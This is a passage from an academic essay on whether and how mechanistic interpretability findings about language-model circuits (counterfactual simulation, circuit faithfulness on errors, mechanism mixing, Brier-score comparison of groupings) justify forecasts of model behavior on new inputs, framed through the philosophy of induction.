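Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*, which Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains with the same example. Researchers compare only the stages at which the species are likely to differ in ways that matter. Mice, rats and humans all begin to break down aflatoxins in much the same way, but at the next stage mice neutralize the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. This made the rat the better model for humans, although nobody had traced the whole process from exposure to tumor in humans. Steel also advises comparing late stages, since earlier differences often show up there too.

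Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, argues that the problem comes in degrees and is better described as a bind than as a circle. What researchers learn about the target can make the original evidence almost, but not completely, redundant. They can measure this redundancy by asking how much their conclusion would change if the original result had been different. If they would reach the same conclusion about people whatever had happened to the rats, the rat study contributed nothing. The bind also covers cases where researchers learn the answer as a by-product, as when a government has to introduce a policy to learn whether it would work there.

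This by-product problem usually arises with networks. To find out which mechanism processes a prompt, a researcher normally runs the network on it, and the run also produces the output. If B is "the output is a refusal", the researcher can read the output and doesn't need to predict it from the mechanism and the 1,000 earlier tests.

### What the run leaves open

Many behaviors are harder to identify from a run than a refusal is. If a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra", the run shows the answer but not whether it is correct, and the user presumably doesn't know. If a model writes a program, an expert may need hours to decide whether it has a security hole. The graded tests still matter in such cases because recording the activations is much easier than grading the output. They also pass Khosrowi's test, because a forecast for the new prompt would change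 if the model had failed half of them.

Developers can also run the check before any harm is done. They can hold back an output until the check is complete. Before releasing a model, they can run a million ungraded prompts and count how many go through a mechanism that nobody has tested. If 20% do, they can focus their grading on those prompts.

Some checks do not need a full run of the network. Huang and colleagues found the variable that determines the answer to indirect object prompts in layers 9 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, so a tester could examine it before the network produced any output. The advantage is small when the behavior is a refusal, because finishing the run takes a fraction of a second.

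### Checking membership by swapping a variable

Huang and colleagues tested whether such a check predicts correct answers. They used five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

- indirect object identification
- deciding whether a price lies between two bounds
- naming the country that a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, when a user asks which book a passage comes from

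For each task, the researchers started from an algorithm proposed in earlier research. They looked for its variables in the residual stream, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. To find a variable, they adjusted a set of directions until swapping the activations along them between two prompts changed the output as the algorithm predicts. For indirect object prompts, the variable is whether the answer is the first or second name. For exam questions, it is the position of the chosen option.

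The more successful of their two new methods, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the same variable is at work on a new prompt x:

1. Run the model on x, and record its answer and the activations that carry the variable.
2. Take a prompt that the model answered correctly in testing, and run it again with the activations from x in place of its own.
3. Compare the output with what the algorithm predicts for this combination.
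4. Repeat with other correctly answered prompts, and use the share of successful swaps as the score for x.

One of their shifts replaced American names with those of ancient Chinese poets. Suppose x is "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the school. Li Bai decided to give a book to", and the model answers "Du Fu", the second name. One of the tested prompts names Anna and then Tom, and its correct answer is "Anna". If the variable from x carries "second", inserting it should change that answer to "Tom". If swaps like this succeed on many tested prompts, the variable probably produced the answer to x as well.

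For a task with a single variable V between the prompt and the answer Y, the method estimates

P(Y | V) ≈ [P(Y | V, U₁) + P(Y | V, U₂) + … + P(Y | V, Uₖ)] / k,

where V comes from x and Uᵢ is everything else in the run on the i-th tested prompt. Averaging over many backgrounds removes whatever they contribute, so the estimate depends on V alone.

The swap needs an expected value for comparison, which Huang and colleagues allow a tester to take from either the prompt or the model's answer. To take it from the prompt, the tester must work out which name is right and could then check the model's answer directly, so this option is circular again. Taking it from the model's answer avoids the circularity but misses one type of error. If the network computes "first" where it should have computed "second", and the later layers follow that value, every swap succeeds and the wrong answer gets a high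 score.

The second method, *value probing*, requires less compute. A linear classifier is trained to predict the variable's value from the activations on correctly answered prompts. The score for a new prompt is the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A low score means that the activations lie between those for the familiar values or far from all of them.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two older ones. The first uses the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. The second is a classifier trained on activations from answers graded right or wrong. For each task, they made two kinds of shifted input, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy, by 1 to 27 percentage points. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, on which guessing would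 get 0.5.

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 kinds of shifted input. The table shows six of the ten.

| Task | Change | Model's confidence (best version) | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object | Language of the names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Country | Language of the template | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Country | Worked examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.931 |
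| Exam questions | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Wording of the request | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Huang and colleagues show the difference more clearly in an extra experiment on the country task. They put two worked examples in each prompt, both about cities in the same country, and varied that country. The model's accuracy was 89% with Vietnamese cities and 72% with Surinamese ones. Over the same range, the AUC-ROC of the model's confidence in its first few words fell from 0.903 to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation that compared whole answers scored between 0.916 and 0.947 throughout.

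The ordinary classifier scored 0.955 on familiar price questions but only 0.627 when the currency symbol changed. It had evidently learned a pattern that separates right from wrong answers only under the original conditions, much like the gerrymandered classes that fit every test so far.

The same type of classifier also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693, when it was trained on activations known to carry the variables. On prompts with Chinese names, value probing scored only 0.611 for the variable on which swaps scored almost perfectly. A plausible explanation is that unfamiliar names move the activations away from the region where the classifier learned to read them, although the model's later layers can still use them. A swap directly tests whether the later layers use the activations, so it is better evidence that x belongs to the class.

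The share of flagged answers that are wrong depends on how often the model is wrong, so these scores can't be read as error rates. Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. In a test set with equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. If the model is wrong on only 4% of the prompts that users send, then out of 1,000 answers the check flags 32 wrong ones and 192 correct ones, so only 14% of the flagged answers are wrong. Of the 776 answers that pass, 8 are wrong. Passing the check therefore reduces the expected failure rate from 4% to about 1%, but failing it is weak evidence of an error.

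### Where the check fails

On exam questions in their usual format, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the model's confidence at 0.810. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little they know about the mechanism. A question about international law and one about abstract algebra share only the multiple-choice format, so the algorithm covers only how the model turns a chosen option into a letter. A model that has learned something false about treaties can choose the wrong option and still output that option's letter. Membership in this class therefore mostly predicts that the model will output the option it has chosen.

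Some variables also predict poorly even though they strongly affect the output. In general, the better a set of activations did in interchange interventions, the better it predicted correct answers. But activations in some early layers had almost perfect interchange scores and still predicted weakly on shifted inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. This agrees with Steel's advice to compare late stages, since two prompts that match at layer 5 can still diverge at layer 20.

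The method also assumes that a model will probably be wrong when it stops using the familiar mechanism. That held often enough in these tasks to give good scores, but nothing guarantees it. When the name movers in GPT-2 small fail, the backup name movers usually still produce the right name. The record of a class supports forecasts only for its members. To forecast failure for prompts outside the class, a tester needs separate evidence about whatever mechanism replaces the usual one.

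### Circuits that omit the model's errors

Huang and colleagues located their variables on correct answers, so they could not learn from those variables how the model goes wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in published circuits by checking whether they make the same mistakes as the full model.

In one test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 small had to choose between the two names in each of 100,000 indirect object prompts, and it chose wrongly on 884. They ran four circuits for this task, replacing everything outside each circuit with its average value. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The original circuit by Wang and colleagues had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors, choosing the right name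 on the rest.

Whether those errors count against the class depends on how a tester decides membership. A tester who puts all indirect object prompts in the class, because the circuit is faithful on average, includes all 884 errors. The definition of "handled by circuit C" is stricter, since it requires the circuit to reproduce the model's behavior on the prompt in question. Applied to the 100,000 prompts, the percentages for the original circuit imply roughly these counts:

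| | Model correct | Model wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit agrees with model | 98,620 | 134 | 0.14% |
| Circuit disagrees with model | 496 | 750 | 60% |

The result therefore counts against the circuit as an explanation but makes it a good basis for predicting whether the model's answer is correct. A tester can run the model and the circuit on a new prompt and compare their answers without knowing the right one. The model is almost certainly correct if the two answers agree, and more likely wrong than right if they disagree.

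This works because the circuit is better at the task than the model is, so it can be used to check the model's answers. It works less well on harder tasks. On a set of difficult science questions, one circuit for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, agreed with the model on 80.3% of its correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. The model was wrong on 40% of all the questions, and on about 32% of those where the circuit agreed. The result also depends on how the tester disables the rest of the network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with those from another prompt instead of with averages, the original indirect object circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors and only 91.2% of the correct answers.

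The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits fail to reproduce them. Errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find the Gemma circuit, yet it still reproduced them less often than correct answers. Some of this gap arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal logits, so a small change can reverse the choice. Comparing errors with correct answers that had equally close logits narrowed several gaps but left a clear difference for every indirect object circuit. Exceptions included a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, which reproduced the model's errors slightly more often than its correct answers.

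Zhang and colleagues looked for the missing parts of the indirect object circuit. They added 63 combinations of an attention head and a position in the prompt, which raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same form reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and simply favoring the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

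The larger circuit explains GPT-2 small better than the smaller one does, but its agreement with the model is weaker evidence that the model is right. Among prompts where model and circuit agree, the model's error rate is about 0.12% with the smaller circuit and 0.66% with the larger one, which is close to the rate for all prompts. A complete circuit would agree with the model on every prompt, so every prompt would belong to the class and membership would not help predict errors. To make better predictions with the larger circuit, a tester has to divide the class by the influences that circuit reveals.

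One such influence is the object being given. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model predicts "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Information about the object reaches the S-inhibition heads and changes the signal they send to the name movers, which then copy the wrong name. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object's position with what they would have taken from the word "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit reproduced but the original circuit did not. A second influence comes from heads in the first layer, which changed the representation of the correct name so that later heads were less likely to copy it. Inserting this influence into the original circuit was enough to cause 35 of the 137 errors.

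The name movers copy a name in all these cases, whether the name is right or wrong, so a tester who checked only that step would put the successes and failures in one class.

### A feature that marks failures without causing them

The object also matters in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, which used 300 indirect object prompts and a stricter scoring rule. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts whose object was "the keys" and on 19 of the 255 with other objects. One learned feature, labeled "cryptographic keys", was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes.

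Removing the feature from the activations did not help: accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. This result does not support the natural explanation that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys and that this disrupts its choice of name. When the researchers generated the prompts again with other random seeds, the model still failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts, but the feature was the strongest sign of failure in only one of five runs.

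The description "activates the cryptographic keys feature" identifies the failures in this collection very well, but mainly because it identifies prompts that contain a particular word. A tester would have no evidence for using it to predict failure on a prompt about encryption that never mentions "the keys". The swaps in counterfactual simulation guard against this mistake because they test whether the activations affect the answer, which a classifier trained on the same activations would not show.

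### Sound mechanisms that others outvote

A reliable mechanism can also run on a prompt without determining the model's output. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on closing parentheses in a line of Python. After "print(str(str(str(123", for example, a model needs four closing parentheses, which its vocabulary contains as a single token. All seven models were perfect when the answer was one or two parentheses, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% when it was four.

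Most attention heads and MLP neurons, judged by what they add directly to the logits, favored the right token for only one of the four numbers of parentheses, and many also raised the logits of wrong tokens. A few did much better. In CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, one head favored the right token almost every time for all four numbers, while the full model averaged 96%.

Contributions to the logits add up, so several unreliable components can together outweigh a reliable one. Suppose the reliable head adds 3 to the logit of the right token, while three unreliable components add 1, 1 and 1.5 to the logit of a wrong one. The wrong token ends up ahead, 3.5 to 3, although the reliable head did exactly what it does on prompts the model gets right.

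To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. The information needed to answer correctly must therefore already have been in the model. The evidence that interference caused the original errors is less direct, because strengthening any component that favors the right token would help somewhat. But the same heads, with the same factor, worked for every number of parentheses, so they were not just pushing the model toward one answer. The method failed for GPT-2 small on four parentheses, and the researchers could not explain why. It also raised accuracy on arithmetic, by up to about 20 percentage points for multiplication in one model, but had no effect for several other combinations of model and operation.

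A tester therefore can't count x as a member of the class just because the reliable head runs on it. The membership condition also has to cover the components that oppose the head. Their effect can vary from prompt to prompt, so a tester who has seen the head outweigh them 1,000 times needs some reason to think that they are no stronger on x than they were in those tests. For instance, a sign that the prompt is a test could activate or suppress a competing component.

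Comparing the token the head favors with the model's output is again a useful check. If the head has a good record and the two differ, the tester has a reason to distrust the output, even without knowing which other components caused the difference.

### Three mechanisms behind one answer

In other tasks, the mechanisms normally cooperate, and the network changes how much it relies on each. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how models answer a question such as "What does Tim love?" after a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and found three mechanisms. The *positional* mechanism stores the relevant pair's place in the list, here the fourth. The *lexical* mechanism stores the name in the question, Tim, and retrieves whatever the text pairs with it. The *reflexive* mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, "tea".

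On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. The experiment separated them by inserting activations from the last position of a second prompt into the run on the first. The second prompt was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" If the positional mechanism is in control, the model answers "jam", the second item in the first list. The lexical mechanism gives "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first list. The reflexive mechanism gives "pie", the answer to the second prompt.

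In a list of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others fell on groups near the indicated position. The researchers described the mixture with a score for each group i:

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + [a if i = l] + [b if i = r].

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. N is a bell curve around p, and its width σ and the weights a and b vary with position. The curve is wide in the middle of the list, so the positional mechanism supports neighboring groups nearly as much as the right one, and the model's choice of group depends on the other two mechanisms.

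In one of the models, this formula matched the distribution of answers with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based on the earlier view, that the model simply picks the group at the indicated position, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all 20 groups as equally likely. The bell curve without the other two mechanisms scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which member of the group the question asked for. The mixture of mechanisms appeared in all nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

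Earlier research had found strong evidence for the positional mechanism in lists of two or three groups, where almost every group is at the beginning or the end. It would have been a bad projection to treat "retrieves the answer by position" as a mechanism class and extend the results from those lists to long ones. The model did use the positional mechanism on the tested prompts, and the mechanism still operates in longer lists, but it is not precise enough there to find the answer alone.

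Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the groups. The mixture of mechanisms changed little as the text grew about tenfold. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and the positional one carried almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first group.

All three mechanisms process a prompt from the middle of a long list, so it makes little sense to ask which of the three classes it belongs to. A tester could instead group prompts by the weights of the mechanisms, or use the formula to predict how often the model will choose a neighboring group at each position. The mixing of mechanisms may explain why the 2026 transfer tests by Rai and colleagues found that circuits for different list positions became less interchangeable gradually, with no sharp boundary.

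### Forecasting when membership is uncertain

Testers often assign a prompt to a mechanism class because it belongs to a familiar task. The same transfer tests suggest that this is unreliable, since only 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded, counting each direction separately. The researchers designed the variants to differ, so transfers between ordinary prompts may succeed more often, but sharing a task is not enough to establish the premise that x belongs to K.

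If the premise is only probable, the forecast has to allow for that:

P(B | x) = P(K | x) · P(B | K) + P(not K | x) · P(B | not K).

Suppose the model is right on 99% of K. A tester who therefore forecasts 99% for x is treating x's membership in K as certain. If a check makes membership only 90% likely, the probability that x belongs to K and the model is right is 89.1%. The model may also be right if x is outside K, but how much this adds depends on how often it is right on similar prompts outside K. The tests of K provide no evidence about that, so the forecast can be anywhere from 89.1% to 99.1%.

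A tester can remove uncertainty about whether a new prompt belongs to the class by using the check to define the class, for example as "prompts on which at least 90% of swaps succeed". Running the swaps then settles membership. The success rate predicted for members must come from graded prompts that passed the same check, and it will reflect any wrong answers that the check lets through.

Passing the check may not mean the same thing on new inputs. For swaps, the results of Huang and colleagues give some reason to think it does, at least for simple tasks whose mechanism researchers understand. Even for those tasks, AUC-ROC measures only how well a method ranks answers, and a tester needs a fixed threshold. A method could rank Portuguese answers as accurately as English ones but give them all lower scores, so that a threshold of 90% would exclude most of the correct ones. If it gave them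 higher scores, more wrong answers would pass. Grading a few hundred Portuguese answers that pass would reveal this second problem. If 300 randomly chosen passing answers were all correct, a tester could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the Portuguese answers that pass are wrong.

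## Comparing two rival groupings

A tester who can classify a new input may still have to choose between two groupings, such as one by wording and one by mechanism. Both may predict well on the tested inputs but give different forecasts for the new one. Choosing between them requires a measure of how well each predicts.

### A definition and a score

A grouping can be used to predict whether a new input will produce a behavior. The predicted probability is the rate of that behavior among the tested members of the input's class. For a stated behavior and range of shifted inputs, one grouping is *more projectible* than another if it better predicts the behavior on held-out inputs from that range. Held-out inputs are those the tester grades but does not use to calculate the class rates.

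The *Brier score* is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Comparing only predicted and actual totals can hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a rule forecasts 100% for 50 prompts that never produce the behavior and 0% for 50 that always do. It predicts the total exactly but gets the worst possible Brier score, 1.

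Suppose that the rule forecasts p for a class whose actual rate in the new range is q. The average score for that class is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster therefore does worse on average by reporting anything other than an honest best estimate, a property that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls strict propriety. Averaging over all classes, where class k contains a share wₖ of the inputs and q̄ is the overall rate, gives a formula that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives for any forecasts with finitely many values:

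Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − q̄)² + q̄(1 − q̄).

Statisticians call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability, despite its name, is an error, which here measures how much the rates changed between the tests and the new inputs. Resolution measures how strongly the classes differ on the new inputs. Uncertainty is the same for every grouping, so a comparison depends only on the other two. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended this split to other strictly proper scores and to more than two outcomes, and argued that low reliability error and high resolution are desirable for reasons independent of scores.

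### Conditions to check before scoring

A grouping can score well by luck or without helping anyone forecast, so it should meet six conditions before a tester compares it with a rival.

1. Its definition does not mention which inputs anyone tested. Otherwise a class can apply the record of one circuit to the untested inputs of another.
2. A tester can decide membership without knowing whether the output is right. The two classes "right answers" and "wrong answers" would score a perfect 0 and forecast nothing.
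3. The rates stay about the same when the tester divides the classes further. Suppose that three quarters of a class are short prompts with a rate of 100% and the rest are long prompts with a rate of 60%. The class has a rate of 90%, but that falls to 70% if the proportions of short and long prompts are reversed.
4. The classes are large enough. Estimating a rate from n random tests adds q(1 − q)/n to the expected score. If a model is right 80% of the time and the tester divides 400 prompts into 40 equal classes that don't really differ, the penalty is 0.16/10, or 0.016.
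5. Repeating the extraction gives the same classes.
6. The grouping predicts better than a random partition into classes of the same sizes. In the example with 40 classes, chance alone would make the observed rates vary with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which could easily look like structure.

Groupings by wording meet the fifth condition almost automatically, but groupings by mechanism often have trouble with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing two settings of a circuit-finding method applied to a Llama model left an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical circuit for the task, where 1 would mean identical connections. That alone doesn't prove the classes changed, since circuits with different connections can do the same job, as the copying circuits studied by Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

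*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives more direct evidence from one model and one task. At a fixed size, circuits from different but defensible analyses resembled one another more than random circuits did. But their functional agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be 0 even when raw agreement is high. For example, if two analyses each independently put a random 90% of prompts in the same class, they would agree on 82% of prompts and have a kappa of 0. The low kappa suggests that "handled by circuit C" might apply to almost unrelated sets of prompts, depending on which analysis found C.

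Some of the instability can be removed, and some of it reflects the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same data and found a circuit for each. The four circuits were at least as similar, and often more similar, with an improved method for scoring connections than with the standard one. But in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits for individual prompts overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. A tester who repeats an extraction should therefore keep the mix of templates constant, so that real differences between templates aren't mistaken for noise.

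Circuit extraction can be very stable, at least for image models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits from 40 runs with different random seeds, across 100 image categories. But repeatability doesn't make a grouping useful. Sorting prompts by their first letter is perfectly repeatable, yet it would probably fail the sixth condition.

Rai and colleagues found that their clusters of prompts beat random partitions only in the clearest cases, and they leave open how to assign a new prompt to an existing cluster. Until someone settles this, the clusters describe only the tested prompts and can't be used to make predictions about new ones.

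### A worked comparison

An invented example shows how the ranking of two groupings that pass these checks can still reverse. A model reads a sentence about a gift, such as "John gave Mary a book", and must name who now has the object. Some prompts end with a question ("Who has the book?") and others with a sentence to finish ("The book now belongs to"). The model uses mechanism 1 for some prompts and mechanism 2 for the rest. All 400 tested prompts are in English and use the active voice.

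| Grouping | Class | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Questions | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Wording | Unfinished sentences | 140 of 200 | 70% |
| Mechanism | Mechanism 1 | 245 of 250 | 98% |
| Mechanism | Mechanism 2 | 75 of 150 | 50% |

Both groupings separate the prompts better than chance would. A random split into two halves would rarely produce a gap of more than 8 percentage points, and the gap is 20 points for the wording grouping and 48 for the mechanism grouping. If the rates hold on new prompts of the same type, the wording grouping would score 0.150 and the mechanism grouping 0.106. Giving every prompt the overall rate of 80% would score 0.160.

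The tester now tries 100 prompts in the passive voice, such as "Mary was given a book by John". Half are questions and half are unfinished sentences, so the wording grouping predicts 45 + 35 = 80 correct answers. The network processes only 20 prompts by mechanism 1 and the other 80 by mechanism 2, so the mechanism grouping predicts 19.6 + 40, or about 60. The model gets 60 right. The passive voice evidently affects accuracy by changing which mechanism runs, and a grouping by wording cannot capture that change.

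The next 100 prompts are in a new language, and again half are questions and half are unfinished sentences. The model processes all of them with mechanism 1. The mechanism grouping predicts 98 correct answers and the wording grouping predicts 80, but the model gets only 70 right.

Brier scores also depend on which prompts the model gets right. Suppose that on the passive prompts it gets 35 questions and 25 unfinished sentences right. These 60 prompts include all 20 that use mechanism 1 and 40 of the 80 that use mechanism 2. In the new language, it gets 40 questions and 30 unfinished sentences right. The resulting scores are below, and lower is better.

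| Shifted inputs | Wording | Mechanism | 80% for every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 0.270 | 0.200 | 0.280 |
| New language | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.220 |

The ranking depends on the shift. In the new language, mechanism 1's rate fell from 98% to 70%, which adds 0.078 to the reliability term, and the resolution is zero because every prompt is in the same class. The result also shows a limit of the third condition. Mechanism 1's rate differs greatly between languages, but dividing the tested prompts further could not have revealed this because they were all in English.

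The same reversal occurs under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. It also occurs in experimental results, not just in invented numbers. On questions about prices, the ordinary classifier that Huang and colleagues tested did better than their variable swaps in the familiar format but worse once the currency symbol changed.

If users send both kinds of shifted prompt, the mechanism grouping has the better average only if more than about 53% of those prompts are passive, because it gains 0.070 on each passive prompt and loses 0.078 on each one in the new language.

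### Choosing the range of shifts

A range of shifted inputs is itself a reference class, so the definition brings back the problem it was supposed to solve. Suppose the next prompt is both in the new language and in the passive voice. The mechanism grouping has the better record on passive prompts, but the wording grouping has the better record on prompts in the new language, so we have to choose a reference class before we can choose a grouping.

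A record of successful comparisons can also fit a gerrymandered grouping. Let G* sort prompts of up to 40 tokens by mechanism and longer ones by wording. If every prompt so far has been short, G* has the same scores as the mechanism grouping. It can also meet all six conditions, since its definition refers to length and not to testing. More comparisons on short prompts would support both groupings equally, and only longer prompts could distinguish them.

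Goodman gave a general answer to worries about justifying induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, before he introduced grue. People justify an inference by showing that it follows their rules, and they justify the rules by showing that the rules fit the inferences people accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, they change whichever they are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle harmless.

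Something similar happens in circuit research. Researchers used to take one faithful circuit as a sign of one mechanism, until Rai and colleagues found faithful circuits that combined two, which is a good reason to amend the rule. The six conditions can be revised in the same way. But mutual adjustment shows only that a community's rules and judgments fit together. Two laboratories could each reach a stable fit and still make opposite forecasts for the same prompt. Agreement with past practice, like entrenchment, is no evidence that the next forecast will be correct.

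John Norton's answer is to stop looking for a general rule. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do.

The two inferences have the same form, but the first is so safe that chemistry books rely on it and the second is weak. They differ in strength because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties (sulfur, which has several forms with different melting points, is an exception), whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Norton holds that all inductions are licensed by facts of this type, each of which holds only in some domain. He doubts that the rule can be repaired by requiring samples from a "uniform" class, because he doubts that anyone can say what "uniform" means in general without ending up with "a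 class for which the rule works".

This suggests asking whether a mechanism class is more like bismuth or wax. A circuit that averages over two mechanisms is clearly like wax. For mechanism 1, the license would have to be a fact such as "this mechanism finds the recipient equally well in any language", which the 100 prompts in the new language refute. A narrower fact, that the mechanism is about equally accurate in active and passive English sentences, has not been refuted, although it was tested on only 20 passive prompts. One broader fact of the right type may already have some support. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Sun (2025) found that how consistently a model applies its circuitry across variants of an input predicts how well it generalizes, for example to longer inputs.

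Norton describes the advantage as moving the risk from the rule of inference to a fact. Whether mechanism 1 depends on the language is an ordinary research question, but nobody knows how to investigate whether "project within mechanism classes" is a good rule in general. In the limiting case, the fact and the evidence together entail the conclusion, so the inference adds no further risk. For example, if a tester knew that a model was either right on every input in a class or wrong on all of them, testing one input would show which.

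The facts that license an induction rest on further inductions, as Norton concedes about emeralds, and those need licenses of their own. He argues that this regress is neither infinite nor demonstrably harmful, because tracing it back just means giving the ordinary scientific reasons for each belief, though he leaves open how these chains of reasons end. His reply is fair for chemistry, where the chains run through two centuries of other results, but research on circuits has few such results, and many of those come from a handful of small models and simple tasks.

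Norton also says that the facts license an induction whether or not the scientist knows them. That may be right about whether an inference is good, but a person who vouches for a model needs to know that the inference is good. When nobody knows the relevant fact, nobody can use the theory to approve either grouping, which is the correct result, and the tester has to collect more evidence.

The remaining reply is that the tester's purpose determines the range. A developer about to release a model in Brazil has good reason to care about Portuguese prompts and little reason to care about Finnish ones. This choice is no more arbitrary than a bridge engineer's decision to test for the loads that traffic will impose. The purpose can also set the weights. Someone who expects four fifths of the shifted prompts to be passive should use the mechanism grouping, which would score 0.218 against 0.258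 for the wording grouping, while someone who expects only one fifth should use the wording grouping.

The developer's purpose seems to be the right basis for deciding which inputs matter. Once a developer has fixed the behavior and the range of inputs, which grouping predicts better is a matter of fact. Developers should state the range before they see the scores, because anyone who can choose it afterwards can pick one that favors either grouping. But knowing the purpose isn't enough to predict what will happen on unsampled inputs from that range. If the Brazilian users send long prompts and the tester has scored only short ones, the mechanism grouping and G* remain tied. Breaking the tie takes either scores on some long prompts or a fact of Norton's type, such as evidence that length doesn't affect the mechanism. Wu and colleagues point out that a task has practically unlimited templates,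 so sampling alone will never cover them all.

### Does a record in one model count for another?

Developers replace their models often, so it would save a lot of work if a grouping that worked in one model could be trusted in the next. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could justify that trust. Researchers study particular models, each with its own architecture, starting weights and training data, and nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. Trott notes in passing that including particular prompts in the definition of the reference class would make it still harder to choose. A tester has to include them, because a success rate is measured for a particular model on a particular set of prompts.

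Before asking whether a finding carries over, one has to say what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. Trott proposes five respects in which they might match:

- function, or what the components do
- position, such as the layer they are in
- development, or when in training they appear
- relations to other components
- configuration, meaning the region they occupy in the space of weights or activations

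Trott tried two of these on a very simple component, an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one. The data came from nine training runs, with different random starting weights, for each of four Pythia model sizes. In nearly all the runs, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

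This is encouraging for anyone who wants to find the same component in another model, but it is only weak evidence about success rates. Trott defined the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. Projecting a success rate from one model to another requires at least that the components match in function, and even that is not enough. Two models could find the recipient of a gift by the same steps, yet one could be right 98% of the time and the other 80%, because other components interfere more in the second.

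Other research suggests that models share algorithms more often than they share components. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study that followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components changed, but the algorithm stayed stable and tended to recur in models of other sizes. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) learned a map from the important components of a small model to those of a larger one. For Llama-3 models with one and three billion parameters, the map located circuits about as well as a direct search of the larger model did, even on tasks left out of its training. Its faithfulness score, averaged over circuit sizes, was 0.44, compared with 0.38 for the direct search and 0.25 for a random map. The map worked less well across larger gaps in size, and much less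 well for Qwen-2.5 models. On the indirect object task, even the direct search scored only 0.28, so matching it on that task is weak evidence that the circuit transferred.

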